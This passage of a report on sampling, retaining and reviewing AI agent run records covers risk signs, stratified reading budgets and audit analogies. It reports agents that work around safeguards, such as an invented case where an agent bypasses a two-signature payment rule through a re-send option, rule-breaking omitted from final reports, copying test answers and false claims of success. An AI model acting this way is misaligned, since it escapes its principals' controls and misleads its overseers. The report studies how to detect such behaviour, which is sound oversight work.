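| Hindsight | 99 to 100% at every load | 2.6 MB per second | under 3.5% |

Tail sampling did badly under load because the collector could not keep up. The services began to drop spans, and most of the traces that reached the store were incomplete.

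Hindsight's 99 percent measures how reliably it collects rare cases once a trigger fires. The test program fired a trigger for every rare case, so the figure doesn't show how many real problems would set one off. The trigger must also come quickly. *The Benefit of Hindsight* reports that with 100 megabytes of memory per machine, the system still stored more than 90 percent of the rare cases when triggers came three seconds late, but fewer than 20 percent when they were 6.4 seconds late. The researchers estimate that the default of one gigabyte holds about a minute of data.

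Agents produce text much more slowly than busy web services produce spans, which makes this design more attractive. The company's runs take up 80 gigabytes a month, so one gigabyte would hold about nine hours of them, and a one-terabyte disk would hold about a year. Even if the company logged every model request in full, the disk would still hold two weeks of runs. A customer's complaint or a strange bill could then serve as a trigger, as well as an error code.

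Hindsight can also collect the requests that came just before the one with the symptom. In a test on a file system, the researchers sent ten resource-intensive requests that briefly blocked a queue. The trigger fired on a later request that had waited too long in the blocked queue, and Hindsight recovered all ten requests that had caused the delay by also collecting earlier ones. This feature would be worth copying for agents, since dangerous runs may come in bursts. When one run turns out to be harmful, investigators will want other runs from the same customer or software version, including those that matched no rule.

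### Checking a run while it is still going

Deciding too early to keep a run wastes a little storage, but a discarded run can't be recovered. During a long run, it therefore makes sense to allow decisions to keep it but to postpone any decision to discard it at least until it ends.

A newer mode of the Collector applies the rules to each batch of spans as it arrives and keeps the trace at the first match. But it doesn't recheck earlier batches, so it can't detect a harmful sequence of acceptable steps. According to pkg.go.dev, it also drops any trace that hasn't matched a rule by the end of the wait, so a long run still needs a long wait.

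An AI monitor could instead reread the whole run so far at each check. With ten evenly spaced checks of a 20,000-token run, it would read 5.5 times as much text as with one check at the end. If Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 2,000 tokens of analysis each time, this would cost about 2 cents a run, or $21,000 for the company's million runs, compared with $3,000 for one check per run. Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If each check flagged 1 percent of harmless runs independently of the others, ten checks would flag almost 10 percent of them.

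The monitor can read less if it checks only when the run has doubled in length since the last check. It then reads at most about twice the text of the finished run in total, however long the run gets. But the gaps between checks keep growing. In a run that lasts ten hours, a harmful step just after the five-hour check would go unread for nearly five hours. That delay may be acceptable for deciding which runs to store, but it is far too long for stopping an agent.

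The monitor could also read a short summary that a program updates after every step. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) built such a program, which tracks an agent's goal, the files it has touched, its tool calls and any errors. They tested it on 12 real sessions with 112 megabytes of records. AI models that read the summary scored 85 to 87 percent on questions about what the agent was doing. Models that read the last part of the raw record instead scored about 48 percent and used 14 to 15 times as many tokens.

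The researchers wrote the questions to match the fields in the summary. They caution that only the savings are likely to carry over, and only for questions those fields cover. In the sales-report run, the summary could list the files the agent opened and the commands it ran, but it has no field for whether the agent had permission to use the password.

### Keeping every run in a smaller form

People often can't predict which records they will need. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Alibaba combined head and tail sampling, and that over 30 days in 2024 about 27 percent of its engineers' searches for traces failed because sampling had discarded the traces. In one case, analysts needed particular requests from four days earlier, which nobody could have picked out at the time.

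Mint, the system they built in response, keeps some information from every request. It splits each trace into a pattern that many traces share, such as the order of operations or the fixed part of a database command, and the values that vary, such as a customer number. It stores each pattern once and records which traces fit it. It keeps exact values only for traces that match a sampling rule. For the others, an engineer gets an approximate trace, with variable text left blank and numbers given as ranges.

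In tests, this reduced storage to an average of 2.7 percent of the original and network traffic to 4.2 percent. During 14 days of real searches at Alibaba, every search returned at least an approximate trace. Huang and colleagues estimate that approximate traces support about 80 percent of the functions of Alibaba's trace exploration tool.

Patterns work less well for agents because the dangerous part of a run is often one of the values. A pattern for the sales-report run might show that the agent read a log, searched a folder and started a report using a password, but it would leave blank whose password it was. Agents also write much more free text than web services do, so their runs will probably share fewer patterns.

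Other systems shrink records in different ways. *ClawTrace* (2026) uses a fixed program to turn each agent session into a short summary card. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025), which deals with ordinary software, proposes keeping selected spans from a trace instead of all or none of them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that a long agent task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. But different failures may make different tokens relevant, and these systems choose what to remove before anyone knows which failure to investigate.

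Agent records contain so much repetition that a company can shrink them a good deal without losing anything. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured what eight agent frameworks, the software packages used to build agents, leave on disk. In one stress test, an agent that reread a 2-kilobyte file 200 times left 323 megabytes behind. The researchers then split the stored records into chunks, kept one copy of each distinct chunk and replaced the repeats with references to it. This reduced the space needed by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and they could still reconstruct everything they could before.

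Their measurements also show that a company may have made a sampling decision without noticing. Among the frameworks that stored something and answered every test question correctly, the amount stored varied by a factor of 15.7. SmolAgents stored nothing with the settings tested, and CrewAI stored too little to reconstruct the agent's conversation.

### Keeping everything for a fixed time

The simplest policy, recording every run in full and deleting it after a fixed period, is probably the best one for most companies that run agents. A retention period is also a sampling rule, since each run has an inclusion probability of 1 until the deadline and 0 afterwards. It works like tail sampling with a wait of weeks instead of seconds.

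How long a company should keep its runs depends on how long harm takes to come to light. Suppose the average is 30 days, and any harm still hidden has the same chance of being discovered each day. If the company keeps its runs for two weeks, which Sigelman and colleagues give as the minimum that Dapper's users wanted, it will still have the record for 37 percent of harms when they are discovered. Keeping runs for 30 days raises this to 63 percent, and 90 days to 95 percent. In practice, more harms may surface very late, because some stay hidden until an outsider complains, so a company without data of its own should lean towards a longer period.

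Ninety days of the company's runs take up 240 gigabytes, which would cost about $7 a month to store at the 3 cents per gigabyte assumed earlier. Logging every model request in full would raise that to about $180. Records can be much larger if they include files and saved states. In a supply-chain business that Yu and colleagues measured, the median task left 715 kilobytes, but one task in ten left 81 megabytes or more, and the average for each recorded round of work was about 56 megabytes. At that average, the company would pay about $5,000 a month to keep 90 days of runs, or between about $150 and $1,050 if removing repeated chunks saved as much as it did in the tests. The highest of these figures is only about twice what the company pays for Claude Fable 5.2 to read 10,000 typical runs.

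The retention period should start when a run ends, because agent sessions can last for weeks, and a 14-day limit counted from each step would delete the beginning of a three-week session before it finished. A complaint or an alarm should also suspend deletion for all runs that might be related. Similarly, in Hindsight, a machine normally can't overwrite a trace once a trigger has fired for it.

The company could also keep the flagged runs, and a random 1 percent of the others, past the deletion deadline. The random sample would rarely include a dangerous run, but it would let the company compare this year's ordinary behaviour with last year's and test new monitors on old traffic.

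Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to delete records early, since each extra month of records adds to what a thief could steal and what the company must search when somebody asks it to erase their data. If the law or a contract requires deletion after 14 days, the company can still have a cheap monitor read every run before then and keep the runs it flags, where the rules allow it. The company could not recheck a deleted run if a complaint arrived in the third week, so the first reading would have to be better.

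## Which signs mark a run as worth reading?

Agents often go wrong without producing errors or slowing down, so these usual signs of trouble in ordinary software are weak signs for agents. Researchers call a run a silent failure when it ends badly but the agent's closing message sounds fine.

### A quick, successful and harmful run

In an invented example, an accounts clerk asks an agent to pay 40 supplier invoices today and then goes home. The company requires two signatures for any payment above $10,000, and one invoice, for $48,000, has only one signature. The agent reads this rule and pays the other 39. When it tries the last one, the payment tool replies "awaiting second signature", which counts as a normal reply, not an error. The agent then finds an option for re-sending payments that the bank has returned. It notes in its reasoning that the bank never returned this payment, but it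 uses the option anyway, and the money goes out. The run takes four minutes, and the agent truthfully reports that it has paid all 40 invoices.

A rule that flags errors or delays would skip this run. An agent that behaved properly might look worse, because it could spend an hour checking for the second signature and then report only 39 payments.

The example follows a pattern that Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) observed when they tested 12 openly available models in *Unfinished-Bench*. In each of their 97 workplace scenarios, an agent could finish the task only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2 percent of runs, or 43.6 percent if the software also prompted them to keep going until the task was done. They had nearly always seen the rule before breaking it, and their final reports often left the violation out. The scenarios forced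 a choice between the rule and the task, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

Speed can be a sign of cheating. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) found in *Hodoscope* that agents taking a coding test called Commit0 could copy the answers from the project's stored history. After the test's maintainers removed that history, the model MiniMax-M2.5 took 1,404 seconds instead of 376, and its score fell from 50 to 18.8 percent.

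Passing a check of the final result is not much reassurance either. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found anomalies, such as ignoring an error or acting on weak evidence, in 9.3 percent of 31,135 runs that had passed such a check. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 cases in 1,030 runs where passing tests hid security faults. Tools can also return wrong results without an error. In the experiments of *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents still reported a suspect result in 64.4 percent of the runs where they had been warned about it.

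Phan and colleagues tested rules that looked only for errors and warnings in tool outputs. The rules flagged 25 of 44 failed runs in one set and 9 of 29 in the other. AI models that read the runs found a problem in 72 to 100 percent of them, depending on the model and the set. But every run had failed, so a model that always reported a problem would have scored 100 percent.

### Seven kinds of sign

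The table applies the main kinds of sign to the payment run.

| Sign | In the payment run | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent had access to | It could move money | What the agent did with that access |
| Which tools it called | It used the re-send option | Ordinary tools used for a wrong purpose |
| Retries and refused permissions | A refusal, then success by another route | Harm that nothing blocked |
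| Run length | Four minutes, about average | Harm that takes only one step |
| User complaints | None, since the clerk is pleased | Harm to other people, or harm that the user hasn't noticed |
| An AI model's judgement of the text | The model could compare the rule with the payment | Whatever the text leaves out or the model doesn't recognise |
| Distance from past runs | Few invoice runs use the re-send option | Harm that is already common |

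Tool calls are fairly easy to collect. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that records them at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. But the same call can be right in one run and wrong in another. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that some behaviour is anomalous only given the task's purpose. The re-send option is harmless if the bank has returned a payment, so a better sign is a re-send with no matching return. *TraceDance* (2026), which draws on about 250,000 real agent sessions, uses a similar mismatch, where the agent claims that tests passed but the record contains no test run.

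Looking for runs where the agent was blocked and then succeeded by another route would also have picked out the payment run. In a sample of 178 violations, Lee and colleagues found that the most common method was to use an exception path, like the re-send option, after the tools had blocked the normal one. This method accounted for only 52 cases, so a rule based on it would miss many of the others.

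Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared several of the remaining signs on the same runs in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Their agents handled customer requests for an airline and a shop, and a run failed if it left the database in the wrong state. The percentages below give the chance that a sign ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so random ranking would score 50%.

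| Sign | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 74% | 46% |
| Number of steps | 77% | 59% |
| Distance of the text from past successful runs | 69% | 61% |
| Judgement of a mid-sized AI model | 42% | 52% |
| Distance of the model's internal activations from past successful runs | 78% | 79% |

Run length was a useful sign of failure for the airline, where failing agents kept trying for longer before giving up, but in the shop failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. A company that always reads its longest runs could therefore do well in one department and worse than chance in another. Internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its text, were the best sign in both, but a company that rents its model from a developer usually can't record them.

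This test mostly measured how well the detector spots agents that give up, because only 66 of the 596 failures that the researchers replayed included an action that put the goal out of reach. With a false-positive rate of 10 percent, and 1 percent of runs failing, only 6 percent of the runs the detector flagged had failed. These figures imply that it flagged about 63 percent of the failed runs. If it did equally well on the company's million runs, it would flag about 13 of the 20 dangerous ones, along with 100,000 harmless ones. A random sample of 10,000 flagged runs would include 1.3 dangerous ones on average, compared with 0.2 in a random sample of the same size from all runs.

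A run can also stand out by differing from other attempts at the same task. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that compares repeated runs and surfaces activity unrelated to the task. In six tasks, an agent had read the test files used to grade its work.

AI judges also did poorly in another study. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines runs in which an agent claimed to have done something, such as issuing a refund, but the database showed it had not. Five AI models judged these runs under several sets of instructions. If the best of them chose 10 percent of runs for review, it found 13 percent of the false claims, barely more than random selection would. A simple program that learned from word frequencies found 72 percent. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of success.

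However, the simple program needed labelled examples from the same kind of work, and did much worse when moved between airline and shop tasks. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and today's models may well do better. The question given to the judge probably matters too. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) had a model look for specific breaches of procedure in airline runs that had earned full marks. The model flagged 32 runs by GPT-5, and closer analysis confirmed 30, though this doesn't show how many breaches it missed.

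User complaints are free to collect, but they miss every problem that users do not report, as Husain and Shankar (2025) note in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*. Complaints may also be scarcest where they would be most useful, which is where users cannot check what the agent tells them. In Advani's data, false claims made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in airline and shop tasks, but only 3 percent in telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result. The telephone figure comes from one kind of task and only 15 false claims, so other differences could explain the gap. Users' messages during a run are still helpful. *TRACER* (2026), which predicts failures from signs of uncertainty on both sides of a conversation, lost about 70 percent of its advantage over the best rival method when the researchers removed the user's side.

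### Do chosen runs beat random ones?

In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) tested whether signs that take little computation to detect help people find runs worth reading. Their program uses fixed rules, with no calls to an AI model, to detect users rephrasing or correcting a request, stalled conversations, requests for a human, thanks, failed actions and repeated tool calls. The researchers selected 100 customer-service runs with this program, 100 at random, and 100 from conversations with at least ten user messages. Three annotators, who did not know how the runs had been chosen, marked whether each run contained enough evidence to suggest an improvement to the agent.

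By majority vote, 82 of the runs chosen by signs were informative, compared with 74 of the long conversations and 54 of the random runs. Choosing by signs was clearly better than choosing at random, but its eight-run lead over choosing long conversations could be due to chance. The signs also helped among runs that had completed the task correctly, where 67 percent of the chosen runs were informative, compared with 41 percent of the random ones.

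This is good evidence for triage when problems are common. But 54 percent of randomly chosen runs were informative, so even a perfect method could have done only 1.85 times as well as random selection. The experiment therefore can't show whether the signs would find one run in 50,000. An informative run is also very different from a dangerous one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their signs don't pick out runs that are fluent, unremarkable and wrong.

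Liu and colleagues found anomalies more concentrated when they scored runs on events such as changes to outside systems, failed tools and unresolved doubts. The high-risk group contained 6 percent of the runs that had passed the final check, but 61 percent of the anomalies. However, the risk groups also guided the labelling, so some of this agreement comes from the method itself.

All these methods require someone to decide in advance what bad behaviour looks like. Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to find behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. It needs at least two groups of runs, such as different models taking the same test. An AI model summarises each action without project-specific details, and a program places the summaries on a map with similar actions close together. The tool highlights areas where one group has many actions and the others have few. A person reads examples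 from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

The researchers counted how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. On three coding tests, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 with Hodoscope, compared with 6, 91 and 29 with random selection. The tool also led them to the loophole in Commit0, which nobody had reported before. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar trick from another test, it described the action as a routine step. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the loophole.

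These counts make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they cover only the group in which the cheating occurred. A reviewer who didn't know which of several models to examine first would have to read more. The cheating was also fairly common, at 1.1 percent of actions in one test and 2 percent in another. Zhong and colleagues warn that behaviour found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster, and 20 unrelated dangerous runs in a million almost certainly would not. The method works better when many runs suddenly misbehave in the same way. If a faulty update caused 500 such runs, comparing this week's software version with last week's might well reveal the problem.

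Experience with one live system also suggests that prepared checks mostly catch old problems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of incidents in the system, which had thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks. These tests and checks stopped 87 percent of the incidents from recurring but prevented no new kinds of incident, and the best detector was a person reading the output. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend including some random runs in every batch.

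### When the label is wrong

A sign such as "the agent checked its work" comes from a program that reads the record, and the program can be wrong. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, October 2026) audits such programs. Eight models worked on school arithmetic problems, in up to 1,000 runs each. Their calculator gave a wrong result 15 percent of the time, so the researchers knew exactly what had gone wrong in each run. Fixed rules labelled whether the final answer was correct, whether a wrong number had affected it, and whether the agent had verified a result.

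One researcher compared the labels with the records of 90 runs from a smaller pilot. The labels for correct answers and for the effects of wrong numbers matched the reviewer's judgement every time, but the "verified" label was wrong in 14 of the 81 runs where a comparison was possible (17 percent). The reviewer found real checking in only 6 runs. The rule labelled 4 of those "verified", along with 12 runs in which no checks took place, so three quarters of its "verified" labels were wrong. The rule counted any repeated calculation as a check, so it would label an agent stuck in a loop "verified".

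Agents also got no credit under the rule for silently replacing a wrong number with the right one. Depending on the model, this happened in 10 to 85 percent of the cases that the rules could decide. Results could also change when the agents' behaviour had not. After the team improved its rule for following wrong numbers through a run, the undecided cases for one model fell from 56 of 155 to 6 on the same records.

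The audit has several limits. The reviewer chose which runs to examine, could see the automatic labels, and approved all of a run's labels at once in 67 of the 90 runs. The team had also used some of these runs to improve the rule for wrong numbers, so that rule's perfect score is probably too high. Two other annotators judged 40 random runs without seeing the labels. One agreed with the "verified" label on 31 runs and the other on 27, and they agreed with each other on only 30, so people also find verification hard to judge. All the rules came from the team's own software, and none of the tasks involved harm, so the error rates may be quite different elsewhere.

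Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing the evidence for each label with the label. A reader can then jump to the step that triggered the label and often spot a mistake in seconds. Reassuring labels need the most care, because a false "verified" could mean that nobody opens the run, while a false alarm wastes a reader's time.

### Signs from before the run and signs from the run itself

Some signs are available before the agent acts. Zheng and Yang note that the record of a run often includes its configuration, such as the model and the available tools. A company can add the type of task and the accounts the agent may use. These facts come from the company's own systems, so the agent can't hide them through what it writes about its work.

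The model behind an agent and the type of task can be very informative signs. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, when the rule was in a document and the software urged agents to finish, the share of runs with a violation ranged from 1 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Urging agents to finish raised violations by 22 percentage points in tasks that tempted them to bypass an approval or review, but by only 3 points in tasks that risked leaking data.

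But signs from before a run don't show what the agent did. Suppose that 50,000 of the company's million runs could move money or change permissions, and that these include 16 of the 20 dangerous ones. Reading 10,000 of the 50,000 at random would find 3.2 dangerous runs on average, 16 times as many as reading 10,000 chosen at random from all runs. To do better, the company needs signs that distinguish between runs with the same access, such as a refusal followed by an unusual tool call.

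A list of permissions can also understate an agent's access. The sales-report run would have looked low-risk on such a list, because the agent came across the administrator's password only while it was working. A useful measure of access has to include what the agent could find as well as its permissions.

Signs recorded by other systems are harder for the agent to distort than its own reasoning or final report, which can mislead a monitor. Lee and colleagues ignored both when they decided whether an agent had broken a rule. Their program checked the tools' audit logs and whether the protected item, such as an unapproved payment, had changed. The company in the payment example could do much the same by searching its payment system each night for transfers above $10,000 with only one signature. That search would find the $48,000 payment whatever the agent had written, but the company would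 need a separate search for every rule it wants to protect.

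## How should reading time be divided between suspicious and ordinary runs?

Suppose the company combines several of these signs into a risk score that marks 5 percent of runs as risky. In a typical month, those 50,000 runs include 18 of the 20 dangerous ones, and the other 950,000 include 2. A run marked as risky is then about 171 times as likely to be dangerous as an ordinary one.

The company still has time to read only 10,000 runs. If it reads 9,000 risky runs and 1,000 ordinary ones, picked at random within each group, it will catch 3.2 dangerous runs on average. Its chance of catching at least one is 97 percent, compared with 18 percent for a random sample of all runs.

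Statisticians call this stratified sampling. They divide a population into groups, or strata, and sample a different fraction of each. To estimate a total, they multiply the rate found in each stratum's sample by the stratum's size and add the results. If the company found 3 dangerous runs among the 9,000 risky ones it read and none among the 1,000 ordinary ones, it would estimate about 17 dangerous runs for the month.

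### Catching and counting need different splits

If the company only wants to catch dangerous runs, it should spend no time reading ordinary ones. Each suspicious run it reads adds 0.00036 to the expected number of dangerous runs caught, and each ordinary run adds 0.000002. These amounts stay the same as it reads more, so the best plan is to read suspicious runs until the budget or the supply runs out. If some runs cost more to read than others, the company should start with the group that has the highest chance of danger per dollar.

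Counting is different because each further reading in a stratum adds less information than the one before. The first hundred readings teach the company a lot about a stratum, and the tenth hundred much less, so it pays to spread the readings out. The best split is known as Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. With a total budget C, the number of runs to read in stratum h is:

n_h = C × (N_h × S_h / √c_h) / Σ_j (N_j × S_j × √c_j)

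N_h is the number of runs in the stratum and c_h is the time it takes to read one. S_h is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is √(p(1 − p)) if a share p of the stratum's runs is dangerous. The sum in the denominator runs over all strata and keeps the total reading time within the budget.

The formula comes from the variance of the estimated total, which is the sum of N_h² × S_h² / n_h over the strata, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the split. One more reading in a stratum lowers the variance by about N_h² × S_h² / n_h² and costs c_h. At the best split, an extra dollar must lower the variance equally in every stratum, since otherwise the company could lower it further by moving money between strata. This makes n_h proportional to N_h × S_h / √c_h. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) proves an equivalent result for combining several kinds of measurement.

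When dangerous runs are rare, N_h × S_h is close to the square root of the number of runs in the stratum times the number of dangerous ones. This is √(50,000 × 18), or 949, for the risky runs and √(950,000 × 2), or 1,378, for the ordinary ones. If all runs take equally long to read, the company should therefore read 4,077 risky runs and 5,923 ordinary ones, which means spending more than half of its time on the group that contains a tenth of the dangerous runs. If a risky run took four times as long to read as an ordinary one, the company should read 1,448 risky runs and 4,208 ordinary ones in the same total time.

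The table compares several ways to split the same total reading time. The standard error in the last column is roughly how far the estimated monthly total tends to be from the true one.

| Risky + ordinary runs read | Dangerous runs caught on average | Chance of catching at least one | The same chance if all 20 are among ordinary runs | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
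| 10,000 + 0 | 3.6 | 98% | 0% | no estimate for ordinary runs |
| 9,000 + 1,000 | 3.2 | 97% | 2% | 44 |
| 8,000 + 2,000 | 2.9 | 96% | 4% | 32 |
| 5,000 + 5,000 | 1.8 | 85% | 10% | 23 |
| 4,077 + 5,923 (Neyman) | 1.5 | 79% | 12% | 23 |
| 500 + 9,500 (same rate for both) | 0.2 | 18% | 18% | 44 |

The 9,000 + 1,000 split catches 16 times as many dangerous runs as equal rates do, but its estimate of the total is just as noisy. Each ordinary run in that sample counts as 950 runs, so the estimate jumps by 950 on the rare occasion that one is dangerous. An even split estimates the total almost as precisely as the Neyman split and catches somewhat more dangerous runs. But a standard error of 23 is still very large when the true total is 20, so a company would have to combine many months of data to get a useful figure.

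Neyman's formula also requires the company to know roughly how much danger each stratum holds, which is what it is trying to find out. If the company assumed that ordinary runs were never dangerous, their S_h would be zero and the formula would allocate them no reading time, so the company would never find out if it was wrong. Gupta notes that strata with zero variance may need an explicit minimum sample.

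### Possible harm in place of money

Two strata are a crude way to use a risk score, since a company could give every run its own probability of being checked. Financial auditors have long done this with monetary-unit sampling, in which they sample dollars instead of invoices. An auditor who wants 200 picks from a ledger of $10 million keeps a running total of the invoices and picks a random dollar from the first $50,000. The auditor then checks the invoice that contains that dollar and the one that contains every 50,000th dollar after it. A $5,000 invoice has a 10 percent chance of being checked, and any invoice of $50,000 or more is always checked.

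A company could do the same with the damage each run might cause. Suppose it can read 10,000 of its runs, of which 990,000 could each do at most $100 of damage, 9,900 could do $10,000, and 100 could do $1 million. It would first read all 100 of the runs that could do $1 million. The other runs could do $198 million of damage in total, and the company has 9,900 readings left for them, or one for every $20,000. If it selects runs in proportion to the damage they could do, a $10,000 run has a 50 percent chance of being read and a $100 run has a 0.5 percent chance. A uniform sample of 10,000 would include only about one of the 100 runs that could do $1 million of damage.

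This method guards well against a single disaster if the company knows which runs could cause one. An auditor can read an invoice's amount from the ledger, but a company has to guess how much damage a run could do. Monetary-unit sampling is also weak at finding amounts that are recorded too low, and it can never select an invoice entered at zero. The sales-report run looked low-risk at the start, so its value would have been set too low. A company can limit the damage from such mistakes by giving every run a minimum value, so that any run can be selected.

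The size can also be the chance of danger, or that chance multiplied by the possible damage. If the company reads runs in proportion to their chance of danger, the risky group gets 90 percent of the readings (the 9,000 + 1,000 split) because it holds 90 percent of the dangerous runs. Reading in proportion to the square root of that chance gives the Neyman split. A risky run is 171 times as likely to be dangerous as an ordinary one, but under this split it is only 13 times as likely to be read.

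### When the score misses a new behaviour

All these splits rely on the score. A software update could introduce a new kind of harm that the score doesn't detect, leaving all 20 dangerous runs among the ordinary ones. The chance of catching at least one with the 9,000 + 1,000 split would then fall from 97 to 2 percent, compared with 18 percent for uniform sampling. On average, the company would wait four years for its first find. It would also have little reason to suspect a problem, because finding only harmless runs among the 9,000 suspicious ones each month would look like good news.

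Gupta tested how such a hidden change affects estimates. The study asks what a company can learn about its customers from the choices their agents make. A preliminary experiment used artificial pools of 4,000 records. Every record had a prediction that was easy to obtain, and an audit revealed the true value of a few. The goal was to estimate the difference in value between two product changes. In one scenario, Gupta moved the true difference from 0.0065 to −0.104 and left everything visible unchanged, including the predictions, which still implied 0.0105. The table shows the results over 1,000 repetitions, with 100 audits on average.

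| How the audits were chosen | Typical error | How often a 95% interval contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by past errors | 0.0663 | 88.9% |
| Uniform | 0.0577 | 93.9% |
| Robust mixture of the two | 0.0558 | 93.4% |

Sampling guided by past errors had a 15 percent larger error than uniform sampling, about the same as losing a quarter of the audits. Its intervals also missed the true value about twice as often as they should have. The mixture had a slightly smaller error than uniform sampling. But Gupta built this scenario to be difficult, and the data were synthetic. Even the best method had a typical error of more than half the true difference, so 100 audits were too few for a good estimate with any of the methods.

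The mixture is based on a method from *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025), which considers researchers who have an AI prediction for every item but can pay people to check only some of them. If the researchers favor items the model is least certain about, they must give more weight to items that had a small chance of selection to keep the estimate right on average. An item the model is confident and wrong about will rarely be checked, and when it is, its correction gets an enormous weight. The team saw this problem when they used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose texts for people to label. The model was often overconfident, and the resulting margins of error were often wide.

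Zrnic and Candès (2024) describe a simple remedy in *Active Statistical Inference*, which is to mix a fixed share of uniform sampling into the rule so that every item keeps some chance of selection. Li and colleagues use data to choose that share. They check a first batch of items, estimate the size of the model's errors, and pick the mixture with the smallest worst-case variance, allowing for mistakes in those estimates. On opinion polls and census data, the selected mixture was close to uniform sampling when the first batch was small and relied more on the model as the batch grew.

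For a company with a new risk score, this suggests starting with a large share of reading time on randomly chosen runs and reducing that share as evidence builds up that the score works. The company can't copy the calculation directly, because a first batch of a few thousand runs might contain one dangerous run or none, which is too few to show where the score goes wrong.

Reading only high-scoring runs can also stop a score from improving. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that investigates one claim at a time and updates its fraud model after each. Two characteristics of a claim raised the chance of fraud. When the insurer always investigated the most suspicious claim, it chose one with both characteristics at their maximum every time. After 1,000 investigations it had learned their combined effect, but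 its estimates of the separate effects had settled on wrong values. When it instead drew claims at random in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud, it learned both effects correctly.

The simulated world was very simple, and real claims vary more. But a company that trains its score on the runs it has read has a similar problem. If it reads only runs that had both access to money and a refused permission, it can't learn which of the two matters, or whether runs with neither are safe.

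### What tax agencies do

Tax agencies face the same choice. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some returns because they look suspicious, and others at random to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one selection method could do both jobs. They used the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew what an audit of each return would find. Each method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year, and received the results a year later. The selections for the first two years were random, to give the methods initial data.

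| Selection method | Unpaid tax found in total | Average error of the estimate (bias) | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

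Replacing a tenth of the targeted audits with random ones reduced the tax found by about 5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. It also cut the bias from 16.4 to 6.1 percent in an estimate made with a model trained on all the audits. An estimate from the random audits alone would in theory be right on average, but with about 60 of them a year, its spread was 37.4 percent.

Henderson and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts returns into strata by predicted unpaid tax, chooses a stratum with a probability that rises with its average prediction, and picks a return at random from it. Because each return's chance of selection is known, the method can correct for the uneven selection. The team could make its estimates steadier by giving each stratum a minimum chance of selection, but this usually lost some revenue.

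Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most unpaid tax, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that prediction errors and yearly changes in the returns made the method explore by accident, and they warn that this might not be enough in a larger population. The result may also not carry over to AI agent runs. Nearly half of the random tax audits found at least $200 of unpaid tax, so 60 of them gave the model many examples to learn from, whereas 60 random agent runs would almost certainly all be harmless.

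The IRS has since redesigned its research sample along similar lines, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). In the new design, AI models score every return. The agency draws 1,500 returns at random from subgroups, favoring kinds of return it has not seen recently but giving every return some chance of selection. It then adds 2,500 returns likely to lead to a large change in tax. When a backlog forced the agency to cut the sample for 2020, it dropped the targeted returns and kept the random ones.

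The total is much smaller than the 45,000 returns of 2001, and officials expect the estimates to become less certain, especially for particular groups. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed a tax credit for low earners and now includes fewer than 500 a year. GAO reports that in October 2024 the IRS wrote a plan for evaluating the new design, but was still developing part of that evaluation.

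Random selection can't stop examiners from missing problems in the returns they check. GAO reports that the IRS estimates its examiners miss nearly half of the income tax that people underreport, even in these detailed audits. In a pilot, specialists in wealthy taxpayers looked at some of the same returns as the usual examiners and generally identified different issues. A company could check for similar gaps by giving part of its random sample to a second reader with a different background.

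### Placing checks within a team of agents

Some systems have several agents work on one task and use each other's results, so one bad result can spread. Reading the record only at the end may be too late, and checking every message takes a lot of resources. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of where to check within the run as a budget problem.

The program draws a graph of which outputs depend on which. Each output's weight is the number of rounds since its agent was last checked, multiplied by one plus the number of later outputs that depend on it. The program then places checks one at a time, each where it removes the most unchecked weight from the rest of the graph. At each check, an AI auditor reads everything since the previous checks on the paths leading there. If the auditor finds a problem, the system undoes and repeats only the affected work.

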